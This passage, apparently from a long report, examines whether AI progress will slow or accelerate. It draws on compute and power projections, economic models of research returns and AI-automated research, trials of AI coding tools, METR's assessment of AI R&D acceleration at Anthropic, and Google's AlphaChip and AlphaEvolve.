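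- Another estimated growth from the supply side, with chip production rising 1.3-fold a year and chip efficiency 1.2-fold, or about 1.55-fold together. This reader thought Nesov's figure of 1.4-fold was lower partly because he had assumed that chip makers would keep their profit margins when investment slowed. Nesov replied that eliminating these margins would cut the cost of a system by at most 60%, which saves less than three of the 22 years. But he also reached about 1.55-fold by letting budgets grow slowly, and moved his date from 2050 to 2045.
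- The slowdown could also be worse than he described. If chip sales stop growing, so may the research budgets that make chips better.

Nesov did not particularly expect this future but could not rule it out. By the end of 2026, his 2028 budget looked quite affordable. Amazon alone planned capital spending of $220 billion for 2026, though $770 billion was more than Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend together. Construction, however, was behind his trend. His 2028 system would equal 15 million H100s, four times what Meta plans for Hyperion at the start of 2028. Unless another company builds a much larger site or combines several, growth in training systems could slow before money runs short.

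### Time horizons under slower growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what such a slowdown would do to AI abilities. They measured these by METR's 50% time horizon. In their model, horizons grow with training compute and with better algorithms, and developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take computing power. If computing power for training and for experiments grows at the same rate, then

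growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of computing power

Growth here means the logarithm of the factor by which a quantity increases each year. γ measures how strongly horizons respond to training compute, and λ/β measures how strongly algorithms respond to experiments. If γ is 0.45 and λ/β is 0.95, quadrupling computing power every year makes horizons 3.4 times as long each year, close to METR's original trend of one doubling every seven months. If computing power only doubles each year, horizons become 1.8 times as long.

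The researchers tested the relationship by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Horizons rose fairly steadily with training compute over about four orders of magnitude, though the gains were somewhat smaller at the highest levels of compute.

Under OpenAI's own spending projections, computing growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, the model predicts that AI models will reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth slows. If the smaller gains among the largest models reflect a real pattern, the delay for a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven.

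The model assumes that computing power, rather than the number of researchers, limits the search for better algorithms, so in the model AI systems that do research cannot speed up progress unless they also get more chips. The results hardly changed when Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model. Halving the growth of computing power reduced the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

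Newer measurements fit a fixed relationship less well. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now complete tasks that take an expert about a working week, though they still do worse than people on work that requires judgement. At the original pace, starting from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, models would have reached 40 hours only around the beginning of 2028.

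METR now finds that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. Growth in training compute has not sped up in the same way, so something other than total compute must have helped. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong discussion, suggests that the cause was a one-time increase in reinforcement learning, which developers rapidly expanded until it used about as much compute as the earlier stage of training. This may have moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, predicts for the same reason that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, but there was no sign of this by November. If growth does slow, the model of Whitfill and colleagues may again describe the trend, but from a much higher starting point.

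### The Safety Report's bottlenecks

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also judges that a shortage of chips or energy is unlikely to stop growth this decade if investment continues, although a new chip factory takes three to five years to build and the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts. Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether investment will continue, which is a major reason why they consider future capabilities uncertain. Their agreement with Epoch AI is weaker support than it seems, because they rely partly on the same estimates.

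The report includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and treats all of them as plausible. AI progress could stall, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960; slow, like the discovery of antibiotics; continue, like Moore's law; or accelerate, like DNA sequencing. In the stall scenario, AI in 2030 can do a range of tasks that take people hours. METR's November results suggest that models have already passed that level in software, so a stall would now have to begin from a higher level.

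Governments could also slow AI progress by law or agreement. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) noted that the pace of progress depends on regulation as well as technology. However, a deliberate slowdown would not be an AI winter unless funding and interest also fell.

### Sensitivity to the inputs

Small changes in the assumptions have large effects on these projections:

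| Assumption | Original value | Alternative | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of training compute | 4× a year | 5× a year | Run in 2030 grows from 2 × 10^29 to 8 × 10^29 FLOP, and its power from 6 to 23 gigawatts |
| Share of a company's AI capacity used for one run | 80% | 33% | Available power falls from 8 to 3 gigawatts |
| Arithmetic and length of run | 8-bit, up to 9 months | 16-bit, 3.5 months | H100s needed for 2 × 10^29 FLOP rise from 20 to 55 million |
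| Training tokens per parameter | 20 | 240 | Tokens needed for 2 × 10^29 FLOP rise from 800 to 2,800 trillion |
| Price-performance after budgets stop growing | 1.4× a year | 1.49× a year | Nesov's second 2,000-fold increase comes in 2047 instead of 2050 |

Most of the alternatives are at least as well supported as the originals. Epoch AI currently estimates fivefold growth. Its *Power demands of frontier AI training* attributes only about a third of AI power demand to training, though a company could shift more of its chips to training for a large run. Nesov uses the shorter runs and 16-bit arithmetic, and estimates 240 tokens per parameter (one adjustable number in the network) for very sparse models.

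Bengio and colleagues also write that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without reaching hard limits, but elsewhere that it would grow about 3,000-fold if the current trend continued. Over five years, the first figure means growth of 2.6-fold a year and the second fivefold.

While growth is fast, even a large uncertainty about the size of a limit makes little difference to when developers would reach it. The top of Epoch AI's range for power is 100 times the bottom, but at fourfold growth a year, developers would go from the bottom to the top in just over three years. Once growth falls to 1.4-fold a year, the same increase would take nearly 14 years. Forecasters can therefore estimate when the present pace will end more precisely than when AI will reach a given level afterwards.

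## Economic models: research effort, talent and feedback loops

Money, electricity and chip supply limit how much computing power AI developers can use. How fast chips and algorithms improve depends on research, and economists have models of how much progress a given amount of research produces. These models help explain why Moore's law lasted so long and what might happen if AI systems took over the research.

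### Eighteen times the research effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or 35% a year with continuous compounding. Sustaining that growth took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity, measured as the growth rate per researcher, therefore fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year.

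To count researchers, the economists divided the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers by the wage of highly educated workers. Their 2017 working paper of the same title also includes other measures, and effort rose steeply on every one. It rose 8-fold if each firm's spending is weighted by its share of semiconductor patents, and 352-fold if only Intel and AMD count. The second figure is misleading because Intel was tiny in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending.

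Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder" in the title of Bloom and colleagues' paper. After 25 doublings a chip is more than 30 million times as dense, so the next doubling adds vastly more transistors than the first did, and it is not surprising that it takes more people. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, writing that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is the right question for Moore's law anyway, since the law is a claim about exponential growth.

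Both sides can use the result. Optimists can point out that research productivity was already falling in the 1970s, yet progress continued for four decades because better chips were worth the extra researchers. Pessimists can reply that the industry needs more and more research just to maintain the same rate of progress, and that no industry can expand its research forever.

The economists' model also implies that progress would slow gradually, rather than stop suddenly, if the industry stopped adding researchers. The economists assume that research productivity falls in proportion to A^(−β), where A is the level of technology, measured here by the number of transistors. They estimate β at 0.2 for Moore's law and 3.4 for the American economy as a whole. With β = 0.2, each doubling of A makes a researcher about 13% less productive. If the industry stopped adding researchers when transistor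 counts were doubling every two years, the next five doublings would take about 14 years instead of 10, and by then each doubling would take four years.

Growth in transistor density has slowed much more than that. TSMC's plans imply a doubling time of about ten years, even though the industry has not frozen its research, most likely because β rose as transistors approached their physical limits. The number of transistors per package has kept growing at the old pace, so the original estimate may still hold for what AI developers buy.

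### Whether more researchers bring more progress

Research effort in AI has grown much faster than it ever did in chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research centre GovAI, uses estimates that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and that total staff at AI laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. At these rates staff doubles in less than ten months, whereas the chip industry took about ten years to double its research effort.

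Recruitment cannot continue at that pace for long. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put the number of researchers at the leading companies in the thousands. Forethought (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, guesses that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do some kind of research on AI software, mostly not on the leading models. If the leading companies employed 5,000 of 500,000 researchers worldwide and increased their research staff 2.3-fold a year, they would employ all 500,000 in less than six years. A new doctorate takes about as long, so universities could not train enough new researchers in time. Companies can also hire from other fields, but those recruits need training too.

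Estimates of research effort are rough. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measure effort in some fields by counting the people who publish papers, and the result depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. Research budgets are a poor measure when companies compete for the same experts, because some of the extra money goes to raising their pay.

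It is hard to show that more researchers bring faster progress. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho reanalysed Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy from 1948 to 2014. Productivity and the number of researchers rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.97, so it is very difficult to separate the effect of extra researchers from the effect of ideas becoming harder to find. For that purpose, the 67 years of data carry about as much information as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect.

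They found better evidence in computer chess. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose contributors test each proposed change in thousands of games, and public records show how many tests they run each day and how much the program improves. Progress was faster when contributors ran more tests, and the link was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004). But contributors may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case the testing would be partly a result of progress.

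The quality of researchers matters as well as their number. Tadepalli points out that the standard model treats the two as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If he is right, rapid hiring adds less to progress than one would expect from the number of staff, and the same would be true of adding many AI systems that are mediocre researchers.

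### The technical loop

AI could remove the shortage of researchers by doing the research itself. An early form of this argument is the law of accelerating returns, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil set out in a 2001 essay. He argued that each generation of technology provides the tools for building the next, so progress speeds up. He also argued that when one technology reaches its limits, as he expected the integrated circuit to do, another takes over.

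Kurzweil's simple mathematical model assumed that computing power grows in proportion to knowledge and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, which implies that each discovery is as easy as the last. He fitted curves to the results of research but did not count the growing effort behind them, so his law did not account for diminishing returns or include any condition under which the feedback loop would fail.

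Later models supply that condition. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the useful work it gets from a given amount of computation, and let R be the research input:

dS/dt = c × S^(1−b) × R^a

The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. The exponent a measures how much extra research helps at any one time, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The returns to research, r = a/b, are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

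Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R is proportional to S. Replacing R with S and dividing both sides by S gives

growth rate of S = constant × S^(a−b)

The growth rate rises over time if a is greater than b, which is the same as r > 1, and falls if r < 1. With b = 1, the effect of each doubling of S is as follows:

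| Returns to research (r) | Change in growth rate | Time needed for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Rises 15% | 13% shorter |
| 1.0 | None | The same |
| 0.7 | Falls 19% | 23% longer |

Forethought illustrates the difference with an imaginary AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After two papers, software is twice as efficient, and the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish in a month and a half. The doubling after that takes 4.5 papers, which four researchers write in just over a month. If this continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. But if the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, and the outcome depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding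 them.

Software efficiency cannot grow forever. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that software could become between 10^6 and 10^16 times as efficient before it reached its limits, a range too wide to restrict the forecast much.

A feedback loop that fades can also be very fast at first. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, because Forethought uses a larger b than the table does. Software would still become about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year.

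### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from the past, when people did the research, by comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of effort. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarizes the results of Erdil and colleagues, and later work has added estimates for language models:

| What improved | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
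| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Not given | Forethought, from Epoch AI |
| Image recognition, training | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Forethought, from Epoch AI |
| Learning from fewer examples in games | 1.6 | Not given | Forethought, from Epoch AI |
| Language models, training | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models, running | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

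Most central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. Chess has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of the program's strength. Its estimate is just below 1, but that estimate depends heavily on the method. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, and dividing the first by the second would give an r of 2.4, almost three times the figure from the full statistical model. For linear programming, image recognition and game-playing, Epoch AI had only one average growth rate each.

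Some of the estimates also measure the wrong cost. The feedback loop depends on the cost of running AI systems as researchers, but the estimates for image recognition and the higher one for language models measure the cost of training. Tadepalli mainly uses the cost of running language models, which is closer to what the loop depends on. His data cover only a few open models over a short period, so he combines them with estimates based on training.

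An r only slightly above 1 would take years to speed up progress dramatically. Chan and colleagues average three of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which gives a = 1.40 and b = 1.01. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about a year and a half. With Tadepalli's 1.07 and b = 1, the same acceleration would take about seven years. Software would have to become about 10^14 times as efficient in that time, and could easily reach its limits first.

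Returns in hardware look much higher. Bloom and colleagues' β of 0.2 corresponds to an r of about 5, and their other ways of counting researchers give values between 2.6 and 7.3. Estimates of more recent returns depend on the measure of progress. If research effort still grows by 6.8% a year, TSMC's plans for density imply an r of about 1, while the 49% annual gain in the price-performance of AI chips implies about 6. The true figures are probably lower, because the AI boom has probably made chip research grow faster than that. The feedback loop is also much slower in hardware than in software, because a better chip design is of no use until a factory can make it.

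These estimates assume that AI can do every part of the research. Tadepalli drops this assumption and asks how fast AI research becomes cheaper on the tasks that AI can do, and how fast the remaining human tasks disappear. Progress speeds up indefinitely only if both happen fast enough. If AI labour only gets cheaper, the human tasks eventually limit progress, and if AI only takes over more tasks, the same chips have to cover more work.

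To measure automation, he combines METR's time horizons with the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests. He concludes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. The returns on automation are 3.45, well above the threshold, though the range is 0.60 to 8.22. The returns on efficiency are the 1.07 in the table. When he drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases, but he warns against reading this as a probability. The more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases. METR's horizons have grown even faster since the data he used, but that does not help if efficiency is the constraint.

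### Experiments need computing power

The main objection to the technical loop is that AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, and tests use the same chips that run the researchers. Economists write this with a formula in which experiments and labour can only partly replace each other:

research output = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is the computing power for experiments and L is the amount of research labour, both set to 1 today. When ρ is negative, a shortage of one input limits what the other can achieve. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers ρ = −0.2. If labour becomes unlimited while K stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks to zero and output approaches (½)^(−5), or 32. At that value of ρ, research with today's computing power could never be more than about 30 times as fast as it is now, however many AI researchers there were.

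Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. If AI systems matched human experts using that many tokens, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. That is 4,000 times the labour of 5,000 people, but under the formula it makes research only 13 times as fast. A 13-fold speedup would still transform the field, so the objection limits the acceleration more than it rules it out.

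Ho and Whitfill's figures for AI laboratories strengthen the objection. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, while staff grew 2.3-fold and computing power 3.7-fold. If computing power accounts for two thirds of the research input and people for one third, the combined input grew in logarithmic terms by ⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85 = 1.15 a year and efficiency by 1.1, so r is about 0.96. But AI can replace only the people. With the chips fixed, only a third of this return feeds back into the loop, which leaves about 0.32, far below the threshold.

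The usual reply is that software progress also reduces the compute that experiments need. Researchers can also learn from small experiments and extrapolate, as they already do with scaling laws, and some improvements need no experiments at all. Chan and colleagues accept these points but argue that efficiency gains won't reduce the compute needed if only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs are informative. Developers will use the gains to make those runs larger, and the experiments will have to grow with them.

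Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research, using data from four AI laboratories between 2014 and 2024. In one version of their model, labour can replace computing power fairly easily, but in the other, which assumes that experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, it can hardly do so at all.

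Epoch AI notes that software and hardware have improved at similar rates, which may mean that new algorithms depend on better hardware. If so, estimates of r from a period of rapid growth in computing power are too high for a world without that growth, which is a good reason to doubt that software alone can sustain an acceleration. A large training run can also take three months or more at present, and extra researchers do not shorten it unless they find more efficient methods or ways to improve a finished model.

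The objection is much weaker while developers keep buying chips. Suppose the shares are still one third and two thirds, but computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, as the industry's has recently, and AI does all the research work. Better software and more chips would then both add researchers, and growth in software efficiency would settle at about 3.6-fold a year, compared with threefold now. If developers stopped buying chips, the loop would fade, and with b = 1 each further doubling of efficiency would cut the growth rate by 38%. On these figures, the technical loop strengthens a boom but still depends on the financial loop that pays for the chips.

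### Investment, hardware and software in one model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines these pieces in a simulation of the world economy. In the first part of the model, investment pays for chips, factories, data centres, and research on hardware and software. The model multiplies the resulting computing power by software efficiency to get what Epoch AI calls effective compute.

The second part converts effective compute into work. Training larger models raises the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do, and running more copies adds digital workers to do them. The third part combines this labour with human labour and ordinary capital to calculate the economy's output. Some of the output goes back into chips and research, and the cycle repeats. Investment can therefore speed up growth even when returns to software research are too low to do so alone.

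*GATE* includes several limits on growth. Ideas get harder to find, and hardware can approach a maximum efficiency. Energy supply and the heat that large-scale computing releases into the environment also restrict growth. Building data centres quickly costs more than building them slowly, so the economy cannot put all its savings into them at once. Tasks that AI cannot yet do become bottlenecks, because tasks only partly substitute for each other. Users can also add a resource in fixed supply, such as land. They can change most of these settings, which makes *GATE* more useful for comparing assumptions than for predicting a date.

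Some of *GATE*'s simplifications favour steady growth. The model leaves out shortages of training data, and it treats all progress in algorithms as a single number, although some methods help only at large scale. A single planner, who knows the future in the standard version, chooses how much to invest for everyone's long-term benefit, and there is no stock market, lender or competing company. An optional setting makes the planner unsure how much computing power automation will need, which can reduce investment. But the planner never panics or runs out of credit, so the model cannot estimate the chance of a crash like those in railways and telecoms.

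## Trials and workplace data: does AI speed up AI research and chip design?

The technical loop, in which AI helps to build better AI and better chips, works only if AI makes research faster in practice. Randomised trials are the most reliable way to find out, but the trials so far covered tools from 2024 and 2025. Newer evidence suggests that AI now speeds up at least one leading developer considerably, but it comes from AI companies, which decide what to publish. There is much less evidence on chip design.

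### Randomised trials of programmers

In an early trial at Google, AI reduced the time engineers took on a complex task by about 21%, though the confidence interval was wide. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 of the company's software engineers the same task and randomly assigned who could use three AI features.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 developers completed tasks they had chosen themselves, on projects where they had an average of five years' experience. Each of the 246 tasks was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, and developers who could use it usually chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected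 AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

The two results are compatible, because people who know a large project well have less to gain from an assistant that doesn't. But AI tools soon improved, and in August 2025 METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
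|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | 96 | −21% | Wide |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| METR, from August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| METR, from August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helps. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

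Holding back a few tasks from a trial can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take nine hours each and the other two take two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 76, a saving of 24%. If the developer withholds the two tasks on which AI helps most, the trial shows a fall from 80 hours to 72, a saving of only 10%.

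The developers could partly predict where AI would help, which makes this problem worse. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date. Even the second trial used tools from before the rapid progress of 2026, and neither trial measured AI research.

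The developers' mistaken belief that AI had helped them still matters because companies often ask their own staff how much AI speeds them up. Reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It cited the small sample, the wording of the questions and its own earlier finding that people answer such questions inaccurately.

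### Choosing experiments

AI researchers also have to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, a skill often called research taste. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared AI models with people on this skill. They wrote eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model, and recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

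The experts and the models described each experiment to a separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Using the same agent for everyone controlled for programming ability. Otherwise, a fast programmer could have won by trying more ideas rather than choosing better ones. Because the experts also had an AI programmer, the test does not compare AI with people working unaided.

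Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. At that ratio, the model needs about 17 hours of chip time to match what the expert achieved in 40. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including the expert's pay.

This result weakens the argument that a shortage of computing power for experiments will hold back AI researchers, since choosing experiments twice as well has a similar effect to doubling chip speed. But the tasks were small and had clear scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half. With so few tasks, that drop could be due to chance.

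Their other measurements are less favourable to a rapid technical loop:

- The efficiency of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models reach a good result much sooner than before, but their best results are improving more slowly.
- None of the 540 AI submissions that they classified contained a component new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so 40 hours on one chip may simply be too little for an invention.
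- The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, and then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

### Progress inside the companies

The most direct evidence on AI research comes from Anthropic, where a METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying performance data, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the earlier pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI would account for about 0.8 of the increase.

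The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

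Anthropic's own estimate was similar. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of the company's August report described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. This agreement adds little independent support, because METR relied on the company's data.

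The writer Zvi Mowshowitz expects the acceleration to continue. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But it also thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger role in late 2025. The part of the trend that AI explains is therefore less than a year old, too short a record to extrapolate with much confidence.

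Google's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, came to a different conclusion about Google DeepMind's own research, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work but people remained involved.

DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a much weaker claim than Mowshowitz's, in which AI does the work largely by itself.

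Both of DeepMind's statements could be true. AI can contribute a great deal to progress without making it faster than before. If ideas are getting harder to find, as they have in the chip industry, AI may only be supplying the extra effort DeepMind needs to keep up its pace. The statements also date from different times, and DeepMind released more Gemini 4 models between the October safety report and the interview. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster, if each release is a smaller step. The October statement bears more directly on speed because it concerns whether research as a whole accelerated, whereas AI could be "a major factor" at any pace.

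### AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve

AI could also strengthen the loop by designing better chips. The best-known attempt is AlphaChip, which Google uses to lay out its own AI chips, called TPUs. Designers have to arrange large blocks of circuitry, many of them memory, so that the wires between them are short and not too crowded. AlphaChip places the blocks one at a time. A formula then scores the finished layout, and training reinforces the choices that led to high scores. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, Nature, 2021) reported that the system took less than six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers.

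Other specialists disputed this. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tried to reproduce the method in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) and found that older techniques and a commercial tool usually did better. Igor Markov, who also wrote the 2014 review of the physical limits of computing, argued in *The False Dawn* (2023) that the Nature paper left out data and details that others needed to check it. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng, Kahng and colleagues had not first trained AlphaChip on earlier chip designs, as the method requires, and had used far less computing power. Nature kept the paper and published an addendum.

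The reply answers much of the criticism of the method, but it doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best commercial tools, because the Google chip designs needed for a fair comparison are confidential. Google's repeated use of the system suggests it is at least useful. In 2024 the company reported that AlphaChip had placed 25 blocks of its Trillium chip with wires 6.2% shorter than in its engineers' layouts, a modest gain in one stage of chip design.

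AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on a wider range of problems. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, reported several results from Google's own operations:

- A better rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.
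- A kernel, or small, heavily used program, for multiplying matrices became 23% faster, which cut the training time of Gemini by 1%.
- AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google planned to use the simpler version in a future TPU.

These figures come from Google, but they are more convincing than a staff survey because engineers can measure them directly. The gains are small. AI chips have recently delivered about 49% more performance per dollar each year, and at that rate a 0.7% gain takes about six days. But 0.7% of $100 billion in computing equipment is $700 million, so the project was well worthwhile for Google. The larger benefit may be the engineers' time saved, since optimising a kernel took days instead of months.

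A broader test suggests that AI still performs poorly on much advanced technical work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models in eleven fields, including chip design, hardware design and AI self-improvement, and the best model scored 12% overall. Because that score combines fields as different as law and chip design, it is a weak guide to performance in either. It also does not measure how much AI helps an engineer who uses it.

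### Why faster tasks need not mean faster progress

AlphaEvolve's kernel shows how a large gain in one task can become a small gain overall. The kernel ran 23% faster, so it needed about 19% less time, but total training time fell by only 1%. The kernel must therefore have accounted for about 5% of the original training time. Even if it had taken no time, training would have been only about 5% shorter.

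The general rule is known as Amdahl's law. If a step takes a share f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Dubach (2026) calculates that doubling the speed of coding makes software development only 14% to 21% faster, because writing code takes 25% to 35% of the time.

Consider a research project that takes ten weeks: three for coding, four for running experiments, and three for planning, reviewing code and interpreting results.

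| Case | Coding | Experiments | Planning and review | Total | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 3 weeks | 10 weeks | 1× |
| Coding 10 times as fast | 0.3 | 4 | 3 | 7.3 | 1.4× |
| The same, with an extra week of review | 0.3 | 4 | 4 | 8.3 | 1.2× |
| Coding 10 times as fast, experiments 2.3 times as efficient | 0.3 | 1.7 | 3 | 5.0 | 2.0× |

Making coding ten times as fast makes the project only 1.4 times as fast, and making it instant would add little more. Extra review is a realistic problem. *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) describes code review as the next bottleneck once AI speeds up coding. The last row uses TasteVal's figure for Opus 5.5 and shows why choosing better experiments could matter more than further gains in coding. By then, planning and review take three of the remaining five weeks.

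The table assumes that researchers do the same work as before, only faster. But they can also change what they do when code takes less time to write, for example by programming a quick test of an idea instead of debating it. Thomas Kwa of METR analysed this substitution in an essay about Anthropic. If other work takes half of researchers' time and code cannot replace any of it, even instant coding can at most double the amount of code they produce. In that case, a company whose code output per researcher more than doubles must have changed how its researchers work.

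But more code does not necessarily mean more progress. In the discussion of Kwa's essay, one software developer said that writing code more easily with AI let their team test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before. The amount of code AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how much AI speeds up its own development. The pace at which new models improve is a better measure, and METR found that this pace had increased at Anthropic. DeepMind's October report found no significant acceleration in the company's own research.

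## The track record of the forecasts

People have predicted the end of Moore's law since at least the 1980s and have warned of a new AI winter almost every year since 2018. Many of these forecasts can now be checked. Predictions of a general collapse have failed so far, but several narrower predictions about chips came true. Optimists have also made bad forecasts, most obviously about self-driving cars, though since 2025 most forecasters have underestimated AI.

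### Rules for scoring

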